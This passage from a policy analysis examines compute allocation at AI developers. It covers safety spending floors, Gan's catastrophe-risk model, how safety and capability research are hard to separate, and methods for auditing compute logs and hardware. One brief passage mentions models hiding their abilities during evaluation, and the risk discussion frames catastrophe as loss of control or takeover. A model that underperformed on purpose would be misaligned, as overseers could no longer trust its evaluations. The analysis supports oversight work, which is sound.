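|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, at most | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% |

None of these lines is specifically for safety. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and, according to the filing as quoted by Gan, assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Spending on safety research is included in the $5.93 billion or more that went on training, research and internal use, but it is not separated from spending on capability research. If Anthropic had promised to spend 5% of its compute on safety, an investor could not tell from these accounts whether it had done so.

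The accounts are much more useful for checking a floor on external inference. AI Futures Project suggests a floor of 70%, and serving paying customers and free users together made up at most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending. The figures are in dollars rather than chip-hours, but with a gap this large, that probably doesn't matter. Anthropic has made no such promise, but if it had, its accounts would be strong evidence of a breach.

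Outsiders need a separate disclosure to learn anything about the safety share. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out. The company calls these figures conservative. The Indian Express explains that it counted compute as capability when it served safety and capability equally.

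The 6% is a share of a total that excludes the compute used to serve customers. If research and development took about two thirds of Anthropic's compute that week, as the half-year accounts suggest, safety's share of all compute was about 4%. Compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). If compute was split the same way that year, safety compute would be a little over 2% of operating expenses, before adding the researchers' pay. The same work can therefore be reported as 6%, 4% or 2%, and each figure would be defensible if labeled with the total it uses. These conversions are rough because they mix one week with longer periods and chip time with money.

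A single week is also too short to test a standing commitment. Suppose safety research uses a steady 6 units of compute a week and all research and development normally uses 100. In a week when a large training run raises the total to 150, the safety share falls from 6% to 4%. A developer that chose its own sample week could report either figure, so a commitment should measure the share over a whole quarter or year.

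### How high to set the floor

Proposals for minimum safety spending also measure it against different totals. In the journal *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. A budget includes salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than the severe risks that most safety frameworks address.

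AI Futures Project sets its 25% floor as a share of all of a developer's compute. The group would start at about 5%, which it considers low enough to accept even if developers effectively spent all of it on capability research. Developers would have to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code, so if they used this compute for capability research, they would fund all of it and share the benefits with their competitors. The regulator would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, before raising the floor to about 25%. The group recommends starting a pilot now, at 5% to 20%, because working out those rules will take practice.

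The 70% floor for external inference is meant to let developers keep earning money from their existing models while taking compute away from building new ones. The two floors leave 5% for capability research, but the group's modelling assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% would, so the effective amount is about 10%.

These levels are easier to compare as shares of the same total. For the table, we assume that research and development uses two thirds of a developer's compute, roughly the share at Anthropic, and we treat the one-third proposal, which applies to money, as if it applied to compute.

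| Level | Share of research and development compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sample week | 6% | 4% |
| AI Futures Project, starting level | 8% | 5% |
| AI Futures Project, top of the pilot range | 30% | 20% |
| Bengio, Hinton and others | 33% | 22% |
| AI Futures Project, later level | 38% | 25% |

On this basis, the one-third proposal and the 25% floor are fairly close. They diverge if a developer also has to devote 70% of its compute to external inference, which leaves only 30% for research and development. A third of that is 10% of all compute, while the 25% floor would take five sixths of the research and development share. A commitment to "a third of research" can therefore become much less demanding if a developer moves compute from research to serving customers, even though the percentage stays the same.

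None of these figures is based on a measurement of how much safety research is enough. AI Futures Project calls its proposals tentative, and starting cautiously at 5% seems sensible because nobody has much experience with such a rule. But Anthropic's conservative estimate already comes to about 4% of all its compute, so a 5% floor might change very little at Anthropic.

### Committing to a share before the research has worked

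Gan's economic model addresses the possible objection that a developer can't sensibly promise a fixed share for years when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

The model has one developer, which initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. During that time, there is a 75% chance of a catastrophe, defined as humans permanently losing control over AI.

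Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. In the baseline, half of this learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example through studying deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Raising the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about 21%, and raising it from 5% to 15% speeds it up by about 37%. Each extra percentage point of compute therefore adds less speed than the one before.

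A regulator wants to reduce the risk but also limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If all the extra compute for safety comes from compute that would have served customers, and the split stays constant, this limit allows a safety share of 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%.

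Gan then supposes that the regulator must fix the shares without knowing how safety research works, and considers 13 possibilities. In some, the research is only a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline, or loses much of its value for stronger models. He compares the regulator's choice with the best constant split it could have picked had it known the truth. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also speed up capability research, committing early adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

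This result is less surprising than it sounds, because learning whether the research is productive would hardly change the regulator's decision. In the main case, when freed compute can go straight to customers, the regulator spends as much on safety as the limit allows either way. The finding supports committing to a share early, but the share depends on how much service customers are allowed to lose, which must be chosen outside the model.

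A choice the regulator wouldn't regret can still leave the risk very high. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9%, and the fixed safety share reduces it only to 96.8%.

If safety research also advances capability, the regulator's choice can be up to 5.9 percentage points worse than what an informed regulator would choose in the same case. The extra research brings better models sooner, so customers lose less from it than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would therefore have chosen more safety spending.

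In the model, a larger safety share early on also works better than a constant one. A developer that puts 25.8% of its compute into safety for the first 30% of the capability gains, and 5% after that, reduces the chance of catastrophe to 52.1% at the same cost to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. Under one reading of OpenAI's pledge, the order would be reversed, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. A developer could commit to lowering its share after a set point, but outsiders would then have to agree on when it had reached that point.

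A minimum for safety spending also doesn't specify what the developer should cut to meet it. With the 11.5% limit, Gan finds that capability research costs less to cut if it takes more than 64% of compute, even when customers could use all the compute that the research later frees. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. This suggests cutting capability research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

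The risk percentages are results of a scenario, not forecasts. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, a figure he took from the same example. His best customer-funded schedule reduces the risk to 51% in the main case, and to 13.8% if the risk at full speed is 25%. The finding about early commitment also depends on the 13 possibilities he chose to test. The model assumes that a regulator can see and enforce how the developer divides its compute, which nobody could do with the accounts that Anthropic has filed.

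## Telling safety research from capability research

A minimum for safety spending means something only if people can tell which spending is for safety. AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very difficult, because most research probably mixes safety with capability, and because the developer understands it much better than the regulator does. The argument against relying on a developer's own labels runs as follows:

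1. Much research makes models both safer and more capable.
2. The developer knows more about the research than anyone who checks it.
3. The developer gains by labelling capability research as safety research.
4. The safety spending it reports will therefore drift away from what the promise meant.

### Research that serves both ends

Training a model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and a better product. Nobody can divide the compute between the two purposes, because a single training run achieves both.

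Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. A tool that finds the part of a network involved in deception might also find the part that makes it fail at arithmetic, and engineers who can see why a model fails can fix it sooner. Researchers may build a tool purely for safety that becomes useful for capability a year later, after the developer has filed its report.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities also overlap with training. To test whether a model can automate AI research, evaluators need hard, realistic research tasks, and a developer can train on the same tasks. The overlap is greatest when evaluators suspect that a model is hiding its ability. To detect this, AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks, but a developer might do the same to make it better at AI research. The difference is what the developer does with the new weights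 afterwards.

Misuse filters and security work add little capability, but a developer would pay for much of both without any safety promise. Customers and insurers may demand filters, and a company needs to protect its valuable secrets. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal and protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

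Monitoring can use enough compute to meet most of a safety spending floor. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a developer monitored everything it ran at that rate, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or a sixth of the total. That would meet two thirds of a 25% floor without any safety research.

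Sometimes even the description of the work fits both categories. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model learns by trial and error, to make its models better aligned. But Dean and Larsen list experiments to improve data among their central examples of capability research.

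Much research mixes safety and capability work, but not everything a developer runs does. The main training run of a larger model, for example, is clearly not safety research. The amount of compute spent on mixed work matters. If 6% of a developer's compute is clearly for safety and another 15% is mixed, the developer could defend any safety share from 6% to 21%, and whether it had met a 10% floor would depend on how the mixed work was labeled.

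### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know very little about how developers divide their work. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public sources and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. The companies had declined to give figures. Three then objected that the estimates were too low, but still gave none of their own. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function", which may well be true but makes the work harder to count.

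Invited evaluators have faced similar limits, as a member of METR's staff describes in *total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence). For its report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to show that each question it asked companies was obviously connected to that risk, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

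An auditor with full access to staff and records would know far more, but some uncertainty would remain because the developer's own researchers often can't predict whether an experiment will lead to a more capable model. The second premise is therefore true today.

### When a false label pays

If a developer must use a minimum share of its compute for safety research, it gains from labeling doubtful work as safety only when it would otherwise miss that minimum. A developer that clearly uses 6% of its compute for safety has no reason to relabel anything under a 5% minimum. Under a 25% minimum, it must either move another 19% of its compute to safety research or relabel that much of its other work as safety.

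Developers don't always choose the label that makes them look better. In its conservative count for its sample week in July, Anthropic classified evenly mixed work as capability research, but it had no minimum amount of safety research to meet.

The drift doesn't require anyone to lie, either. A manager who is short of safety hours near the end of a quarter can look for mixed projects that plausibly qualify. Suppose a developer reports every year that it uses 20% of its compute for safety research, but each year replaces three percentage points of clear safety research with mixed projects. After three years, only 11% of its compute is clearly for safety, yet the developer could defend every label in its reports.

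The argument therefore succeeds against a demanding floor that relies on the developer's labels. A floor might still work if someone removes the reward for mislabelling, measures the capability gains, or decides in advance how mixed work counts.

### Publishing the work

AI Futures Project prefers a publication rule, an idea it credits to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Developers would have to publish the research they do with safety compute, so a developer that used it for capability research would share the findings with its rivals. An auditor would mainly check that the work is public and wouldn't need to judge each experiment's purpose.

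The deterrent is weaker than it first appears because a binding floor requires the developer to use the compute for published work. The developer must therefore choose between published safety research and published capability research. The capability research may still improve its products, even if rivals improve theirs equally. The developer may also gain a head start from knowing the results before publication, or choose experiments that are useful mainly for its own models. The rule works best on a leading developer that cares a lot about staying ahead.

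Apart from its role in enforcement, publication lets other developers use the safety findings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes this benefit in his case for Anthropic's strategy, which relies on other companies adopting its safety methods.

The main drawback of requiring publication is that the research may become less realistic. If a developer has to publish all the code, its researchers may avoid the production code and algorithms behind its best models, although the safety of those models matters most. AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions agreed in advance, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could also ask auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and have to make sure that any capability progress was still made public. These exceptions bring back some of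 the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid, but only for the withheld parts.

Some safety work is also dangerous to publish. Details of a misuse filter help people evade it, and a list of unfixed security flaws helps thieves. A developer could instead donate compute to outside safety nonprofits, which AI Futures Project would also count, but outsiders can't do the developer's internal security work.

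A post on Planned Obsolescence discusses a much broader rule that would require developers to open nearly all their research to outsiders. Researchers at competing companies could then spot capability work wherever it took place, and regulators would not have to define every borderline case in advance. The post acknowledges that this would eliminate nearly all of the companies' intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. AI Futures Project supports this openness in an international agreement, but for a domestic rule it would limit publication mainly to safety research.

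### Auditing the side effects

AI Futures Project thinks another proposal is competitive with publishing the research. The developer keeps the research private, and an outside auditor confirms that it is safety research and estimates how much the developer would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The regulator then adjusts the floor based on those gains.

A simple formula shows what the adjustment involves:

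effective capability share = capability share + spillover rate × safety share

The spillover rate is the amount of capability progress that a unit of safety compute produces, relative to a unit of capability compute. AI Futures Project suggests allocating 25% of compute to safety and 5% to capability. These shares give its effective capability share of 10% if the spillover rate is 0.2, because the safety compute then contributes as much capability progress as another 5% of capability compute.

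If the auditor finds that the rate is really 0.4, the effective share is 15%. Raising the safety floor can't bring it back to 10%, because even if safety took all of the 30% not reserved for customers, its side effects would amount to 12%. The regulator would also have to reserve more compute for customers, so it needs the audit results to set both that reserve and the safety floor.

This approach lets researchers work on production code without giving it to competitors, but the spillover rate is hard to estimate. An insight may be worth little until someone combines it with another, and the people best able to judge its value work for the developer, which gains from a low estimate. An auditor could compare models trained with and without a new method, but that takes compute and works only for methods that are ready to use. The estimate would probably be good enough to catch a large capability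 programme labelled as safety, but not to justify moving a floor from 25% to 27%.

### Counting mixed work as capability

Dean and Larsen more strictly count compute as capability research if the work improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. Developers then can't use ambiguous work to meet a safety floor, and the safety share they report is more likely to be too low than too high.

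In practice the line can't be so strict, because almost any research might help capability a little. Dean and Larsen's category for safety-related use of models inside the company allows insignificant effects on capability. They accept that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases, but argue that this matters little as long as developers can't get large capability gains from compute counted under another category. Reviewers still have to decide which gains are large, but they no longer have to decide a project's main purpose.

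Counting mixed research as capability research would discourage some useful safety work. Suppose a developer can either study how its newest model learns to deceive, which would also improve training, or study an old model with no benefit to capability. Researchers might learn far more about safety from the first project, but only the second would count towards a safety floor. Under a ceiling on capability research, the first would also have to share a limited amount of compute with projects that have no safety benefit.

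The table shows how the three approaches would probably treat the hard examples.

| Work | Publication | Audit of side effects | Strict default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Rivals share the gain | Large gain to estimate | Capability |
| Interpretability tool that helps debugging | Rivals get the tool | Gain may appear much later | Capability, if the help is significant |
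| Misuse filters for customers | Details may help people evade them | Little gain | Separate category |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Some details may be hazardous | Small gain, unless the developer trains on the tasks | Safety, unless the developer trains on the tasks |
| Security work | May expose flaws | Little direct gain | Not capability, but not clearly safety research |

For a voluntary promise made today, the strict default looks like the best starting point because it doesn't require forecasting each project's value or releasing hazardous details. The developer should also report mixed work, filters and security on separate lines, so that it gets public credit for them without counting them toward the minimum. It can also publish anything else that is safe to release.

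The same classification problem affects rules without a percentage. According to The Straits Times, in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. Someone has to decide whether using the model to improve training data for alignment breaks that rule. AI Futures Project, discussing a similar limit, would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. Banning all research use for 14 days would delay safety work only slightly. A ban lasting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would delay it more.

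### A spending floor or a risk ceiling

A more basic objection is that the resources devoted to safety research don't measure its results, even if all research is labeled perfectly. A developer can devote a quarter of its compute to well-meant safety research that finds nothing useful, then release a dangerous model.

AI Futures Project's best guess is therefore that an ideal system would cap assessed risk. Several outside organisations would get employee-level access to each developer and estimate the risk from its operations over a specific future period. The regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare the result with a limit. The group's example of a limit is a 1% chance per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover.

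That limit is extremely high by the standards of other industries. AI Futures Project notes that the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread evenly, is roughly 14,000 times as high per hour. The total risk also grows with the length of the dangerous period. If three companies each run a 1% monthly risk and their risks are independent, the combined risk is about 42% over 18 months. If the rule slows development and extends the period to 30 months, the same limit allows about 60%. A monthly ceiling should therefore come with a limit on the total risk.

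The argument for a risk ceiling is that it rewards whatever makes a developer safer. Suppose a developer switches to an algorithm that needs ten times as much compute but is easier to monitor. A risk ceiling gives the developer credit for the switch, while a safety floor doesn't, because the extra compute goes into building a more capable model. A risk ceiling also rewards withdrawing a misaligned model or giving a named person the power to withdraw one. AI Futures Project adds that a constant limit on research compute delays development mostly while models are still relatively weak, whereas a risk ceiling can slow it later, when the danger is greater.

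But a risk ceiling depends on risk estimates, which nobody can check the way they can check chip-hours. Developers would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could favour one company or punish another through the choice of assessors. Bias in a particular judgement would be hard to prove. A compute rule applies the same percentage to everyone, so AI Futures Project expects corruption to be easier to catch. The group also worries that assessments of near-term risk would give developers too little reason to fund research whose benefits come years later, which is a good argument for also keeping a spending floor.

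Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's SB 53 and has a separate safety policy, which he takes as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use. He considers embedded evaluators a partial answer, but someone still has to decide what a report must contain and when it is good enough.

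At present, a risk ceiling is a better goal than a compute floor, but compliance with it is harder to check. METR's existing risk report contains no numerical risk estimates, so a regulator that adopted a 1% ceiling now would have no estimate to compare with the ceiling.

### Whether to move resources at all

A spending floor applies even when a developer's research poses little danger. By contrast, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would move resources only after automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. The government would specify which activities become dangerous, and at what level. Once a developer passed that level, incentives would shift its compute and staff towards spreading existing AI, or towards research that makes models safer or society more resilient.

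If a developer can comply by serving more customers, a regulator mostly has to identify the dangerous research and doesn't have to decide whether everything else counts as safety research. Resilience work, such as better defences against disease, is also easier to tell apart from capability research than most work on the models themselves.

The think tank is cautious partly because it has doubts about regulation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the downsides. They want any measure to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to do little damage if the risks prove small, and to avoid disadvantaging more cautious developers. They also oppose creating a regulator that others are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

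A permanent 25% floor fails the first of these tests because it applies to all of a developer's compute. The pilot that AI Futures Project recommends, at 5% to 20%, comes closer to passing at its lower end, since 5% takes little compute from other work and published safety research is useful even if the larger risks never appear.

The disagreement depends largely on how long safety research takes to produce results. If a developer can get useful results quickly by spending more once a threshold is crossed, waiting saves money and avoids needless rules. If knowledge builds up slowly, as Gan's model assumes, a developer that waits will have the compute but not the findings when it needs them.

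## Checking how compute is really used

Verifying a minimum for safety compute, a cap on capability research or a rule that shifts resources once a threshold is reached requires knowing how a developer used its chips. In November 2026, AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a developer would regularly report how it divided its compute among different uses and an independent auditor would check the report. Lifland argued for the idea with medium confidence. A week later, Dean and Larsen followed with a procedure, which they published quickly and without much confidence in any single detail.

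### From a job log to published shares

The developer first builds the job database described earlier, where each entry's details depend on the type of job. A research entry points to the code and data, while a customer entry also records whether the exchange is used for training. Dean and Larsen's sample log lists a training job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips alongside customer requests that ran on Google's and Amazon's chips.

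Staff then convert all these hours into one unit, such as hours on an H100, an older Nvidia chip. They can't do this if the log leaves out the chip type. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page, which estimates what a shared computing cluster is worth, reports 810,100 chip-hours for the year to date, but the cluster's software records only that a job used a graphics chip, not which model. If some of the chips are three times as fast as the others, the total would equal about 970,000 hours on the slower chips if the faster ones supplied a tenth of the hours, and 1.6 million if they supplied half.

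Next, AI tools and staff sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, using the strict rule that mixed work counts as capability research. The developer also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. It then publishes the share of compute in each category.

Dean and Larsen's example disclosure gives 64% of compute to capability research, 4% to other research and 19% to customers. Another 2% goes to customer traffic that feeds back into training. They describe this 2% as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is separate from the 19%. They count it as capability, which brings that total to 66%. A second example shows a developer that has slowed down. Capability gets 20%, including about 1% for traffic used in training. Customers get 51%, classifiers 11% and other research 11%, and the remaining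 7% is still idle.

The auditor then has to establish whether the logged jobs were what the developer claims, and whether the log is missing any compute.

### Sampling the log

An auditor can't review millions of jobs, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose the developer has misclassified 1% of its chip-hours. The auditor draws 300 chip-hours at random and reviews the job that each one belongs to. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the misclassified hours, so the chance of finding at least one is:

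1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Cankaya's 2026 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses the same formula. Detecting a 0.1% error rate with the same confidence takes about 3,000 draws.

The auditor should sample chip-hours rather than jobs because jobs vary so much in size. If a log contains a million jobs and one training run used 10% of all the chip-hours, a random sample of 300 jobs has only a 0.03% chance of including that run, while a random sample of 300 chip-hours is almost certain to include some of that run's.

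The 95% figure also assumes that reviewers recognise every misclassified job. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 78%, and the auditor needs about 600 draws to get back to 95%. The developer must also commit to a final version of the log before it learns which entries the auditor will choose. It can do this by giving the auditor a fingerprint of the log, like the one for model weights in the register.

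If all 300 draws are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that the developer has mislabelled less than 1% of its chip-hours. That is just enough to support a reported safety share of 21% against a 20% floor. The auditor can get a tighter bound by sampling only the hours labelled as safety, since only those count towards the floor. 300 clean draws would then show, with the same confidence, that less than 1% of the safety hours are mislabelled, or about 0.2% of all compute. For a ceiling on capability research, the auditor should sample the hours with any other label.

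Finding a mistake is easier than measuring how common mistakes are. If three of the 300 draws are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%.

The sample doesn't have to grow with the fleet to detect a 1% error, but 1% of a larger fleet is more computing. It is the work of 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 and of 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million, which could be a serious research programme. To detect misuse equivalent to 1,000 chips in the larger fleet, the auditor would need ten times as many draws.

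### Finding compute that is missing from the log

Sampling cannot find a job that was never logged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone hiding a violation will target the check they are most likely to evade. The system is therefore only about as reliable as its weakest check.

To look for missing compute, the auditor can work out how many chip-hours the developer had available and compare that with the log. The table shows this comparison for an invented developer with one type of chip over a 90-day quarter.

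| Source | Chips | Hours available per chip | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in place all quarter | 100,000 | 2,160 | 216.0 million |
| New data centre, open for the second half | 40,000 | 1,080 | 43.2 million |
| Chips rented for 30 days | 20,000 | 720 | 14.4 million |
| Total | | | 273.6 million |

If the log contains 262 million chip-hours, including idle time, then 11.6 million are missing, or 4.2% of the total. That is slightly more than the share for non-capability research in Dean and Larsen's first example, and about what 5,400 chips could provide in the quarter. The gap may have an innocent explanation. For example, if the new data centre opened 12 days late, the developer had 11.5 million fewer chip-hours than the table shows, which would account for almost all of the gap.

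The auditor therefore needs several kinds of records. Purchase and lease documents show how many chips the developer should have, and cloud bills show how many hours it rented. Electricity meters help show when a data centre started work and whether supposedly idle chips were idle, but a whole-building meter shows little about what the chips were computing.

Financial accounts can reveal a large payment that matches no known chips, but they don't reliably show how many chip-hours a developer used, because prices change. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. After that increase, $160 million buys only as many hours as $100 million did a year earlier. The auditor has to see the rates and hours in the contracts as well as the amounts paid.

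Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger checks because people can forge documents, although forgery is harder when employees have a safe way to report it. They also suggest asking whether a company's claimed uses of compute make sense for its business. For example, an AI developer that reported using $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

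### Counting a fleet that keeps growing

Developers are adding compute from so many places that even an honest developer may struggle to list it all. The Hindustan Times describes a broker that vets data centres and rents out their computing power to customers ranging from start-ups to Nvidia. One of the sites the broker found in rural America appeared to be a converted chicken coop full of AI servers. The co-founder of the AI company Cohere says that suppliers have cancelled some announced projects and built others much smaller than planned. An auditor who relied on announcements could miss small sites and count large ones that don't exist.

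Ownership is also becoming a poor guide to who uses compute. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and investors will finance a new company to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries are expected from 2027. These chips would not appear in Anthropic's own purchases or on an ordinary cloud bill.

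ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. A count of the chips inside China would miss this compute. In November 2026 the US government began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule goes by a customer's ultimate parent company, and treats data centres that don't answer questions about their customers as possible violators. Auditors could similarly ask every company that rents out chips to confirm which developer used them and for how long.

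The count should include all compute used to build or run the developer's models, whoever owns the chips. Otherwise, a developer could lower its reported capability share by moving experiments to a partner. The count should also include failed training runs, abandoned experiments and the generation of training data, because they contribute to later models. If two developers share a training run, they need to agree how to divide the hours so that they count each hour exactly once.

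An accounting rule also shouldn't penalize developers for being careful. If extra testing counts as capability research because it happens during model development, a developer with a ceiling on compute for that research has a reason to test less. Counting testing separately avoids this.

The same log can be used to check other commitments if each entry records which model the job was for. An allocation report adds up all the jobs in one quarter, while checking a training-compute threshold requires adding up all the work on one model, which may take several quarters.

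### Evidence from the hardware

A developer's staff create its log, so auditors would like evidence that the staff can't easily change. Much of the research on such evidence concerns treaties between rival states, where a government, its chipmakers and its AI developers might collude to deceive the other side.

An auditor checking one company usually has less deception to guard against. Baker and colleagues note that some elaborate sensors become unnecessary if the auditor trusts the counters built into the chips. A chipmaker or cloud provider can also provide useful evidence if it has no reason to lie for its customer. But Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, and suppliers may have a stake in their customers. UA.News reports that Google and AMD tie part of Anthropic's funding to its lease obligations or to bringing their equipment into service.

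*Signed hardware reports* are certificates that a chip signs with a secret key. The chip starts only with approved system software. A certificate can confirm, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. Developers have built a limited version of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tested related technology in confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. But an authentic certificate shows only what one chip did, so the auditor also needs to know that nobody has deleted other certificates.

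Current chips probably aren't secure enough to guarantee this. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's hardware security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) also note that current chips provide little trustworthy data about their own use, so they explore whether measurements of a chip's computing can reveal what it is doing.

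*Network recording* copies the data that enter and leave a group of chips. In Cankaya's design, a device turns this traffic into fingerprints and sends only those to the auditor, while the developer keeps the data. The auditor picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer must then feed the matching data into a sealed computer inside its data centre. The computer reruns the work and checks the result against the record.

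Some of the equipment already exists. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. But Cankaya lists basic unknowns, including what the traffic in an AI data centre consists of, which determines what the system would cost. Nobody has built the fixed-function version of a filter that would stop the recording devices from leaking secrets. Training is also harder to record than customer use, because the chips exchange far more data during training. Baker and colleagues add that recording all the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

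*Sampled re-computation* means rerunning randomly chosen pieces of work to see whether they give the recorded result. Even when the record is honest, the results may differ slightly, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order changes the rounding. Cankaya argues that exact reruns are possible if the developer records the chip type, model weights, software, division of work between chips, and number of requests processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated an exact rerun with a small language model, but the software is a proof of concept and has not been made efficient. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might submit false records designed to pass a rerun, and that tests for such records need more research.

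A newer alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation is correct which doesn't reveal the data. These proofs are slow: one took 803 seconds on a single chip for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Proving only a sample of requests makes the work more manageable. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. With 100 chips making proofs, a day without failures would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same result might take 1,000 chips. The proofs don't cover chips outside the monitored fleet.

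*Power measurements* can help to check whether the logged work explains all the chip-hours. One method in Baker and colleagues' study uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips that can each do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If the auditor assumes that a competent developer would reach 50%, the run would account for only 5.6 million of those hours, and the remaining fifth would look suspicious even though the developer is honest. Utilisation can range from less than 1% to about 90% depending on the work and the hardware, so this method is better at detecting large discrepancies than small ones.

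In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but that developers could probably circumvent the technical methods until much more research was done. Most of the research problems they listed were receiving little or no work. Cankaya's 2026 design is more specific, but it is still a draft and needs to be built and tested. For now, auditors would have to rely mainly on logs, contracts, bills, meters and interviews.

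### Cost, secrecy, privacy and false precision

The cost of an audit based on records seems manageable. Large developers should already have much of the information because they need it to schedule jobs and pay suppliers, and the number of samples doesn't have to rise with every new data centre. Specialised monitoring hardware would cost more. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For scale, 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would be about $90 million.

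Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in a developer's training compute that a large model is on the way. The developer could publish rounded figures after a delay and show the details only to the auditor. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification. Under this arrangement, though, outsiders would have to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence.

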